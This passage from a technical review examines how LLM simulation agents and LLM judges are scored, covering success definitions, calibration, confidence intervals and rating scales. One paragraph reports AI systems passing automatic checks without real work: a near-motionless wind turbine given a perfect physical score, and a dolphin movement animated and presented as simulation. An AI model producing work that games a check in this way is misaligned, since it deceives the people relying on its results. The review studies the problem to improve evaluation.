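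| System | Finished | Numerically sound | Requested quantities acceptable | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |

Foam-Agent finished far more tasks than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD produced four times as many acceptable results. MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 passed 86.9% of the runs in its developers' own test, but fewer than 5% of its results were acceptable in this benchmark, which used a different language model and different tasks. On a harder set of 100 tasks, EasyFoam finished 72 and produced 6 acceptable results. The other three systems each finished between 8 and 27 and produced no acceptable results.

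The definition of success also changes the explanation for a gap. ChatCFD's acceptance rate is 12.7 percentage points higher than Foam-Agent's. If only accepted results count as successes, the whole gap is a difference in success rates. If every finished run counts, ChatCFD loses 6.7 points by finishing less often and gains 19.4 because its finished runs are much more likely to be acceptable. A developer using the first definition might try to make Foam-Agent more reliable, when its main problem is that nearly all of its finished simulations give unacceptable answers.

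*Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of wind around buildings. It counts a result as usable if an independent program can recompute the reported numbers from the raw output and the numbers earn at least some credit. A run can be unusable because the agent left out the times of its samples, included a file from an earlier run, or changed a condition that should have stayed fixed.

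Qu and colleagues' scoring gives an agent up to 60 of 100 points for delivering the right files and records, whether or not its numbers are right. An ordinary agent scored at least 60 on 28 of 30 tasks but earned credit for its numbers on only 6. When they added WindPilot, a program that checks the agent's work while it runs, those 6 tasks rose to 17.

The share of usable results rose from 20% to 57%, but the average score rose only from 62.5 to 72.5. Giving unusable work up to 60 points, like giving failed runs a high score, makes a large practical improvement look modest.

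A definition of success can also be too narrow. In *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, FlamePilot, on 16 advanced fluid-dynamics cases. It ran all 16, but only 7 counted as successes, a rate of 0.438. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the benchmark's accuracy measure, which compares each result with a reference solution point by point, so a reasonable solution can score badly because its grid is slightly different. When they examined the cases by hand, they found the simulated flows physically plausible and some of the grids better than the reference. Their objection to the measure is fair, but they were judging their own system, so their verdict needs an outside check.

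Passing an automatic test also does not guarantee that the simulation shows what it should. In WorldSolver, GPT-5.6 Sol simulated a wind turbine that barely moved. The simulation got a perfect physical score because the forces balance when almost nothing happens, and only the visual judge penalized the missing motion. In Text2Sim, Code2Worlds had to show a soft dolphin squeezing through a narrow tube, but it animated most of the movement directly instead of simulating the forces. Its video received the second-highest visual score of the five systems, 69.70, but its physical score was 39.85, just under the cap of 40 for animation presented as simulation.

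Evaluators need to define success before they separate successful runs from failed ones, and the definition shouldn't depend on the judge's score. Suppose four runs score 50, 62, 70 and 90, and a run succeeds if it scores at least 60. Three runs succeed, with an average of 74. A stricter judge takes 5 points off each run, so only two succeed, with scores of 65 and 85. Their average is 75, so stricter judging has raised the average score of successful runs.

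### When the test causes the failure

Chandratre and colleagues repeated runs that stopped because of problems outside the agent's control, such as a broken test environment or an exhausted service quota, and gave the agent its full time again. They counted runs with invalid model files, failed simulations or time-outs as results and didn't repeat them. *SimuVerity* similarly repeated runs affected by errors in the evaluation software.

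If evaluators can't repeat runs in which the simulator crashed, how they count those runs can change the ranking. Suppose system A succeeds on 70 of 100 cases and fails on 20 through its own mistakes, while the simulator crashes on the other 10. A's success rate is 70% if the crashes count as failures and 77.8% if they are excluded. If system B succeeds on 75 of the 100 cases with no crashes, it ranks first when crashes count as failures and second when they are excluded. We know only that A's success rate would have been between 70% and 80% without the crashes. Excluding them is reasonable only if the simulator is no more likely to crash on hard cases than on easy ones.

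Timeouts are harder to classify, because the agent may be inefficient or the limit may be too short for the task. WorldSolver stops a simulation after 600 seconds. Claude Opus 5's simulations took 101 seconds on average and GPT-5.6 Sol's took 23, so a much shorter limit would probably hurt Opus more, even if the quality of its completed simulations stayed the same.

A limit on the length of replies can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues limited each model's replies to 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models that reason at length before answering could use much of this limit before writing any code. Xie and colleagues caution that these models' scores show what they achieved within the limit, not the best they can do.

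A run that reaches a limit may still contain useful results. In Morpheus.AI, an agent simulated how a worm's reproductive cells develop. The benchmark's one-hour limit stopped the simulation at about 53 hours of the worm's development instead of the requested 87.5. Up to that point, the cell counts were close to the published ones at every time available for comparison. Scoring the run as simply a success or a failure would have meant either ignoring the missing 34 hours or discarding that evidence.

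## How can one tell a hidden gain from no gain, and can calibration recover it?

Suppose a strict judge scores a new system 0.2 points higher than an old one. The expected score gap is the judge's slope times the true gap, so the new system is a full point better if the slope is 0.2, but only 0.2 points better if the slope is 1. We can't tell from the two systems' scores whether the judge was conservative or the systems hardly differ, however many cases we run.

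We can learn more by giving the judge outputs whose quality we already know:

| Test | Judge that hides differences | Judge that shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw worth one point | Score falls by much less than a point | Score falls by about a point |
| Compare its scores with human scores | Slope well below 1 | Slope near 1 |
| Show it pairs that people rated differently | Many ties | Few ties |
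| Have it score the same outputs again | Scores vary widely | Scores barely change |

A judge that fails these tests could have hidden a gain, but there may have been no gain to hide. A judge with a slope of 0.2 also gives equal scores to two systems that are equally good. To find out whether the new system is better, the evaluator needs a better judge, more cases or human scores for both systems.

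### What the confidence interval can rule out

To calculate a confidence interval for the gap, the evaluator runs both systems on the same cases, subtracts the old system's score from the new one's for each case, and averages the differences. If 100 cases give an average difference of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√100, or 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49.

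That interval is in the judge's points. If the judge's slope is 0.4, dividing the interval by 0.4 gives a range for the true gap of about −0.2 to 1.2. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a slight decline to a gain of more than a point.

A much larger test might give a gap of 0, plus or minus 0.05. If the slope is at least 0.4, the true gain is unlikely to exceed 0.125 points, and the developer can conclude that the systems hardly differ. But if the slope could be as low as 0.05, a gain of a full point would still fit the result. More cases can rule out a hidden gain only if we also know that the slope is above some minimum.

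### Planting flaws of known size

The most direct way to measure the slope is to change the quality of some outputs by a known amount. An evaluator could take 50 good reports and make two flawed copies of each, one with a wrong figure and one with the same wrong figure and a missing step. Experts first agree how many points each flaw should take off the score. The judge then scores the originals and copies, unlabeled and in random order. If a flaw that should lower the score by one point lowers it by 0.4 on average, the slope for that kind of flaw is 0.4.

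Running the test with both the conservative prompt and an ordinary one shows how much of the compression comes from the conservative instruction. The test also needs copies with harmless changes, such as different wording. Without them, a judge that marks down every altered report would appear to have detected the flaws.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this by accident in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. They asked ten models to diagnose patients at a South African hospital, and a jury of three LLMs scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 against those of expert panels. The jury was about a point stricter than the experts. The researchers then discovered that they had given the models the radiology reports as images too small to read, so they reran everything with legible ones.

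They published both sets of scores for seven models. Six scored higher with legible reports, by 0.09 to 0.37 points, so this strict jury could detect fairly small improvements. Claude Opus 4.1's score stayed about the same. Opus may not have used the reports, or it may have improved in ways the jury missed. We can't calculate the jury's slope from this accident because no one knows how much the legible reports should have helped.

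Planted gains can also reveal a judge that ranks systems in the wrong order. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) created fictitious models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on a multiple-choice test until its accuracy was 5% or 10% higher. Scoring the models with GPT-4's answers as the answer key badly distorted the ranking, even though GPT-4 answers 84% of the questions correctly.

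Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A model that gives the same answers as the judge scores 100%, while a perfect model scores only 84%. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge reverses the order of a set of models if every model gets right all the questions the judge gets right, at least when each question has two possible answers.

An evaluator who doesn't know the true size of a difference can still test whether the judge gets its direction right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, built synthetic models that should rank in a predictable order on emotional support. Their judging method confirmed 13 of 16 predictions.

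Planted flaws are a limited test because the tester chooses them, and a judge that notices a wrong figure every time may still miss a shallow analysis. A developer can make the test more relevant by taking real outputs from the old system and correcting by hand the defect that the new version is supposed to fix.

### Estimating the slope from human scores

Human scores for a sample of real outputs avoid that problem, but the slope estimated from them can be imprecise. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a slope of 0.4 and noise of 0.9 points, scores outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error of the estimated slope is 0.9/(1.2 × √n) for n outputs. With 100 outputs, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.25 to 0.55, so a judged gap of 0.4 could mean a true gap of anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6 points. With 25 outputs, the interval runs from 0.1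 to 0.7, which is of little use.

At least two people should score each output independently, so the evaluator can correct for the regression to the mean described earlier. The sample should also include outputs from both systems, because the judge may be harsher on one system than the other.

The sample needs enough outputs of about the same quality as those of the systems under comparison, because judges are more accurate on some parts of the scale than on others. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges rate how well answers kept to their sources, on a scale of 0 (severely ungrounded), 1 (moderately ungrounded) and 2 (fully grounded). The judges separated 0s from 2s more easily than 1s from 2s. They agreed less with human raters on long answers, which more often deserved a 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the other judges on short answers but much worse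 on long ones, where it gave too many 2s.

A sample of terrible and excellent outputs can make a judge look better than it is at comparing two good systems. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) chose 300 samples of models' behavior so that the judges' scores would be widely spread. On those samples, the models' average guardedness scores from people and from judges had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 samples.

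### Counting ties and repeating scores

Lyu and Thompson's *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) uses ratings from workers who judged AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. It measures pair coverage, the share of response pairs a worker rated differently that the judge also scores differently. Llama 3.3 70B covered 5.1% of these pairs, and on those it agreed with the worker about which response was better 63.1% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers its accuracy to 50.7%, barely better than chance. The best judge with nearly complete data covered 91% of the pairs and had an accuracy of 65.8%.

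Ties between the old and new systems' outputs are much harder to interpret, because a tie is correct when the outputs are equally good. It helps to compare their rate with the judge's tie rate on pairs that people can tell apart. If the judge ties on 10% of those pairs and on 70% of the pairs from the two systems, the systems are probably similar. If it ties on about 70% of both, we can learn very little about the systems from its ties.

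Scoring the same outputs several times measures the judge's random noise. Bassett and colleagues had their jury models score three diagnoses 30 times each, and the standard deviation was about 10% of the average score, or 0.3 points for a score of 3. In some cases, a judge gave a 3 about half the time and a 4 otherwise. Averaging repeated scores would recover some of the information that rounding removes from a single score.

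However, a judge with low noise can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake consistently. In Huang and colleagues' data, the variation was 0.095 when one judge scored a conversation twice and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as large.

### Three ways to calibrate scores

Calibration starts with a set of outputs, called anchors, that have both human and judge scores. The evaluator fits a rule that predicts human scores from the judge's scores, tests it on anchors left out of the fit, and then applies it to the other outputs.

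A linear fit multiplies the judge's score by one number and adds another, choosing both to minimize the squared errors against the human scores. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. Where a higher judge score goes with a lower average human score, it pools the two groups and gives both the same value. Quantile matching maps the distribution of judge scores onto the distribution of human scores, without using which scores belong to the same output. If a quarter of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the value that a quarter of the human scores are at or below.

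Suppose people score eight anchors from 2 to 10, and a compressed judge gives them scores from 3 to 6:

| Judge's score | Human scores | Linear fit | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 and 6 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 and 10 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10 |

All three methods stretch the judge's scores over much more of the human scale. But none of them separates the two best outputs, which people scored 8 and 10, because the judge gave both a 6. Isotonic regression also adds a tie by pooling the judge's 4s and 5s. If a new system turns 4s into 5s, the gain after calibration is 1.7 points with the linear fit, 1 point with quantile matching and zero with isotonic regression.

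Eight anchors are far too few, and these disagreements would shrink with more. Isotonic regression is especially prone to fitting chance patterns. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that it memorized the anchors when several judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values.

Stretching the scores also stretches their noise. Multiplying by 2.5 turns a gap of 0.4 into the true gap of 1 point, but it also turns a standard deviation of 1.02 into 2.55. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the gap takes 103 cases per system both before and after calibration. Calibration restores the units but leaves the strength of the evidence that the new system is better unchanged.

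A calibration rule that uses more than the judge's score can add information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also calibrates on response length, which lets it lower the scores of answers that the judge favored only for being long. This made its rankings more accurate.

### Why calibration can shrink the gap further

The usual linear fit can make a hidden gain even harder to see, because it finds the best estimate for each output, not for the gap between two systems. Like the hedging judge, it pulls noisy scores toward the average, which also pulls the two systems' averages closer together.

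For example, suppose the true gap is 1 point, so the scores from the judge with a slope of 0.4 show a gap of 0.4 points. Suppose also that the human scores of the anchors contain no errors.

| Method | Multiplies the judge's gap by | Calibrated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit that predicts human scores from judge scores | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Quantile matching | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Dividing by the judge's slope | 2.5 | 1.00 |

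The linear fit cuts the gap almost in half. Quantile matching gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones, but much of the judge's spread is noise, so the method still recovers less than half of the gap. To recover all of it, the evaluator has to estimate how the judge's scores depend on quality and reverse that relationship, which makes individual scores very unreliable.

When human scores are predicted from judge scores, a noiseless judge that halves every difference has a slope of 2. A slope far below 1 means that the judge's scores are noisy or exaggerate differences. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this kind of fit but interprets a slope far below 1 as compression by the judge. That interpretation suits the opposite fit, which predicts judge scores from human scores, and the two are easy to confuse.

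Bassett and colleagues' isotonic calibration shrank the gaps. Before calibration, the best model averaged 3.35, the worst 2.87, and the hospital's ward diagnoses 2.50. Afterward, the averages were 4.01, 3.76 and 3.57, respectively. The spread from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to calibration raising the strict scores while the top of the scale stayed at 5. The pull toward the average probably contributed too, since the jury's diagnosis scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.68.

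We can't tell whether the raw scores exaggerate the differences between the models or the calibrated scores understate them. Average expert scores for each model would show which is true, but the experts scored only 300 outputs from 23 models, about 13 each.

### Results of calibrating real judges

The largest comparison of calibration methods found that they bring judge scores closer to human scores without improving the judge's ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 variants on about 62,600 judge scores from five datasets, all on a five-point scale. Streaming quantile matching, which updates the judge and human score distributions after each new anchor, reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after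 calibration.

This is expected, because a rule that never decreases can't reverse the order of two outputs. It can still reverse the order of two systems' averages, since it may stretch one part of the scale more than another.

Evaluators don't need many anchors for calibration. Stopping after 200 left the error only 5% to 6% above the lowest point it reached in each run. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. A single rule probably can't correct a judge whose standards change from one question to the next, so agent benchmarks built the same way may have the same problem.

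In the essay audit described earlier, Sunkavalli found that simpler methods worked better than quantile matching. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points out of 1000 to 160. A linear fit reduced it to 154, while quantile matching overfitted and reduced it only to 178. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter were still misclassified. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, since each essay had only one.

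Correcting the average alone can leave other results badly wrong. In Lyu and Thompson's study, GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, but its scores were compressed and many lay near the pass mark. It passed 78% of the responses, compared with 61% for the workers. Calibration removed most of the judges' average error, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Each response had one rating, so disagreement among workers limits how high this figure could be.

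Calibrated judges can also agree with one another and still judge poorly. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) fitted its calibration on one set of conversations and applied it to another. The calibration made the judges' score distributions 3 to 10 times more alike, but most judges were no better at choosing the more successful conversation than a rule that always picks the shorter one. In comparisons of how well the system handled the task, that rule was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for people.

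Calibration can make scores worse. Li and colleagues found that it brought some judges' scores closer to human scores but increased the bias in others, and they consider the problem unsolved. The only way to guard against this is to test the calibration rule on human scores that weren't used to fit it, ideally for each system separately.

### Correcting averages with a few human labels

If the aim is to compare two averages, the evaluator doesn't have to correct every score. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects the average directly. The judge scores a large number of outputs, people label a small random sample of them, and the evaluator calculates:

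corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large set + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 50% of 2,000 outputs. In a sample of 100, people pass 62 and the judge passes 52. Adding this 10-point difference to the judge's 50% gives a corrected pass rate of 60%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is severe or compresses the scores, but the evaluator has to correct each system's pass rate separately.

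Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge can save in this way. They define the saving as the number of human labels without a judge that would give the same precision as one label with it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the saving is at most:

1/(1 − ρ²)

ρ² provably can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better at judging than the system is at the task. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, even if it scores a million outputs.

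A judge that is right 90% of the time can still help little. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 of 100 cases and the judge makes 10 errors. In the best case, all 10 errors are false alarms, so the judge flags 20 cases, half of which are real failures. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five failures and raises five false alarms, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25.

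Even doubling the effective number of human labels may not be enough to detect a hidden gain. With success rates near 90% and 100 human labels for each system, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 8.3 percentage points if the two samples are independent. Doubling reduces the margin to 5.9 points, which is still too wide to detect a gain of 3 points.

The limit assumes that human verdicts are pass or fail, people label a random sample, the method ignores the content of the outputs, and the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds. The last assumption fails for many difficult benchmarks. If systems succeed on 30% of cases and the judge is right on about 80%, the limit doesn't apply. The limit also loosens when judging is easier than doing the task, for example because the judge has a reference answer. Using a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system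 can help as much as having up to four times as many human labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, pass/fail verdicts reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities increased the saving, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest models. Lyu and Thompson also found only small gains in precision. If a judge's scores explain 8.5% of the variation in human ratings, the formula gives a saving of at most a factor of 1.09, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores would be at most as precise as 109 human labels alone.

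Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get slightly more from the same labels by modeling the judge's errors. They reverse the earlier formula for pass/fail judges to work back from the judge's verdicts to the true failure rate. If a judge flags 24% of outputs as failures, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs, the true failure rate is 17.5%. If it wrongly flags 15% of good outputs instead, the true failure rate is only 12%. A small human-labeled sample gives poor estimates of these two error rates, so the method first uses it to set a plausible range for each. It then finds the failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the data.

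The ranges make the estimate less noisy, but they bias it if the true error rates lie outside them. When failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge flags good outputs distorts the estimate most, and a conservative instruction is likely to increase this kind of error.

On tests of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that also combined judge and human labels. Adding about 10% more labels would have a similar effect. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% when human labels were scarce. The method handles only pass/fail labels, so it can't yet correct a 1-to-10 score on several dimensions.

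### Can the judge's scores alone rank two systems?

Without human labels, a pass/fail judge can reveal which system is better, but a judge that uses three or more scores may not. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* for an unlimited number of cases, so the result does not depend on sampling noise.

If a pass/fail judge has the same error rates for every system and does better than chance, a system's expected pass rate rises with its true share of good outputs, so the system with the higher expected pass rate is better. If the judge treats only its own outputs differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four systems. The size of the gap remains unknown, because pass rates of 30% and 35% could reflect a true gap of 5 points or of 10.

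An invented example shows what goes wrong when a judge can give three scores. The judge gives system A a 2 on all 100 outputs. It gives system B a 1 on 40 outputs, a 2 on 30 and a 3 on 30. A averages 2.0 and B averages 1.9, so A is better if the judge is accurate.

Now suppose the judge is conservative about the top score, so that only half of the outputs that deserve a 3 get one and the rest get a 2. B has 30 outputs that got a 3, so 60 deserved one, including every output that got a 2. B's true average is (40 × 1 + 60 × 3)/100, or 2.2. A received no 3s, so all of its outputs deserve a 2 and its average stays at 2.0. B is better, even though the judge applied the same standard to both systems. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and more cases wouldn't show which is right.

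The linear equation used earlier rules out such reversals because its slope is the same everywhere on the scale. This judge's slope is lower at the top, which disadvantages the system with more excellent outputs.

Turning every score into pass or fail avoids the problem only by narrowing the comparison. It can show, for example, which system produces acceptable outputs more often, but it ignores any improvement from acceptable to excellent.

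Vossler and colleagues proved that the ranking can be impossible to recover, but not that it usually is. They tested how much the rankings on five benchmarks changed when they allowed a judge's errors to differ between systems. On three, the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones. One of these was MT-Bench, which has many score levels but also large differences between its systems. The correlation was only 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems where the systems' scores were close together, and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, even though its answers are either right or wrong.

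Ordinary confidence intervals gave little warning of this, because they measure how much the results depend on the choice of cases and don't account for the judge's errors. On Omni-MATH, the 95% intervals contained the true rank of only 37% of systems. Allowing for uncertainty about the judge widened the intervals and raised that figure to 74%.

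## Do other ways of asking the judge separate systems better?

Some do, mainly by separating outputs that would otherwise tie, which calibration can't do. An evaluator can, for example, use the judge model's probabilities, choose another scale, split the rubric into small items or show the judge two outputs at once.

Most studies of these methods measure how closely the judge's scores agree with human scores. Agreement can improve without the judge getting any better at telling good outputs from worse ones, as often happens after calibration. A direct test of that ability is to count how often the judge gives the higher score to an output already known to be better.

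### Using the model's probabilities

When an LLM is about to write a rating, it computes a probability for each number it could write. An ordinary rating keeps only one of these numbers, either the most likely one or one drawn at random. A probability-weighted score, also called an expected score, multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds the results:

expected score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

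Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities to two outputs:

| Output | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system's | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |
| New system's | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |

Both outputs receive a 7 if the evaluator uses the most likely rating, but their expected scores differ by half a point. Averaging many randomly drawn ratings would show the same difference, but reducing the standard error of each average to 0.1 would take about 40 ratings per output. Computing an output's expected score takes only one call to the model.

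The benefit is smaller when an evaluator averages over many cases. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their variance is 2.25, of which random drawing contributes about 0.4 in this example. Removing it reduces the number of cases needed by about 18%. Expected scores also can't reveal a difference between two outputs if the judge's probabilities are nearly the same for both.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested this method after the comparison described earlier between ordinary ratings and GPT-4's preferences. The table also shows how often two of the paper's twelve judges gave tied scores or put a pair in the wrong order.

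| Judge | Scale | Better response scored higher | Tied | Worse response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A judge can give fewer ties without separating systems any better. The longer scale halved InternLM's ties, but its wrong orderings increased as much as its correct ones, as we would expect if the ties had been broken at random. Llama did better, with correct orderings up 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones up 4.3. If we count each tie as half right, the longer scale raised accuracy by an average of only 0.6 percentage points across the twelve judges.

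Expected scores brought larger gains. On ten sets of response pairs, ordinary ratings from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, gave an average accuracy of 74% for Phi-4 and 76% for Llama 3.3 70B. Expected scores raised both to 80%. In another test, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts and GPT-5-Mini ranked the answers to each one. Using expected scores raised the correlation between Llama's ranking and GPT-5-Mini's from 0.30 to 0.45.

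Despite the improvement, the usual measure of agreement barely changed. Phi-4's average correlation with reference ratings was 0.59 with either method, and Llama's went from 0.61 to 0.60. Llama's expected scores also varied little from one response to the next. Its rankings improved because the expected scores kept small differences that rounding had hidden, not because it used more of the scale.

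The method doesn't work with every judge. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 74% to 64%, and its rank correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, which is worse than chance. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number, so it produced no usable expected scores.

Two related methods worked better for Qwen. The first is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 78%, but most of the scores were close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor measure of how much better one response is. The second is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the judge model. This also reached 78% with Qwen and raised Prometheus's accuracy from 66% to 73%. A probe requires access to the model's internals and response pairs for training.

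### Does the numerical scale matter?

A judge should give an answer equivalent scores on any scale, such as 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thirteen scales, including unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on each scale, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the researchers converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100.

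Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the score on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points. The effect was larger for tasks such as writing, where the judge has to weigh several qualities, than for questions with checkable answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests to chatbots, the average was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 on the 0-to-100 scale and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. An evaluator who changed scales between testing an old system and a new one could easily mistake a drop like this for a decline in quality.

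The judge tended to give round numbers even when they didn't fit the scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer largely solved this on a set of mathematics problems, where the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, that share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

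This instruction could help when a judge never uses the top of its scale, as can happen with a conservative prompt, but it could also cause a ceiling effect. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini already gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. Two systems that both received that many 5s would tie on at least 58% of cases. Many of those answers may have deserved full marks, but when two excellent answers both get a 5, the scores can't be used to tell which is better.

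Kim and colleagues compared discrimination across judge models, not across scales. They calculated the probability that a correct answer would score higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. It ranged from 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. Judges with more stable scores were not always better at this. When the scale changed, Gemma 3 4B's scores moved by more than 10 points in 88% of cases, compared with 15.7% for Qwen3 8B, but Gemma was slightly better at separating correct from incorrect answers (0.875 versus 0.841).

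A scale's starting number matters even when the number of levels stays the same. Fujinuma had small models score 1,600 news summaries on four five-level scales (0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7). The table shows the rank correlation between the models' coherence scores and human ones.

| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
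| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |

The 1-to-5 scale was best for both Qwen models but third best for Llama. On the 2-to-6 scale, Llama models tended to give a 4 and Qwen models a 2, regardless of the summary.

Fujinuma reduced this bias with contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate which ratings the judge tends to favor. The method divides the judge's probability for each rating by the smaller model's probability raised to a chosen power, then picks the rating with the highest result. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 3, while the smaller model assigns 0.8 and 0.1. With a power of one-half, the results are 0.56 for a 2 and 1.26 for a 3. The rating changes from 2 to 3 because much of the judge's preference for 2 seems to come from a bias it shares with the smaller model.

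The method raised Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation across the four scales by 11.7%, from 0.392 to 0.438. Most of the gain came on the scales where the judge had done badly. On the 1-to-5 scale, the correlation was already 0.468 and rose only to 0.470, so an evaluator could exceed the method's average by using that scale without changing the decoding.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Six LLMs and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on each scale. Agreement between the LLMs' average scores and the students' was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10, where 1 is perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, however, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale.

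These differences aren't direct evidence of how well a judge discriminates, because the measure also falls when a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The students changed scales too, so some of the variation may come from their scores. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the result doesn't favor a scale with only a few whole-number scores.

The three studies give the most support to a familiar scale such as 0 to 5 or 1 to 5, but none shows that it is best for every judge. Kim and colleagues used the 0-to-5 scale as their reference, so their results can't show that it is more accurate than the others. The evidence against narrow scales with unusual endpoints is stronger than the evidence for familiar scales. Allowing fractions is a sensible way to reduce ties on a short scale.

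### Splitting the rubric and checking the evidence

A judge may compress scores because words such as "clear" and "well supported" leave it to decide how good a 3 or a 4 should be. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a text-scoring method meant to make those decisions more specific.

An LLM first turns the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, and the evaluator uses the same checklist for every text. The judge marks each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. It also has to quote supporting passages, and a program checks that the quotes appear in the text. The program combines the marks into scores for qualities such as organization. A calibration rule fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts these into an overall score.

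The table compares RULERS with asking GPT-4o-mini directly for an overall score, before and after similar calibration. The figures measure agreement with human scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Texts | Direct score | Calibrated direct score | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
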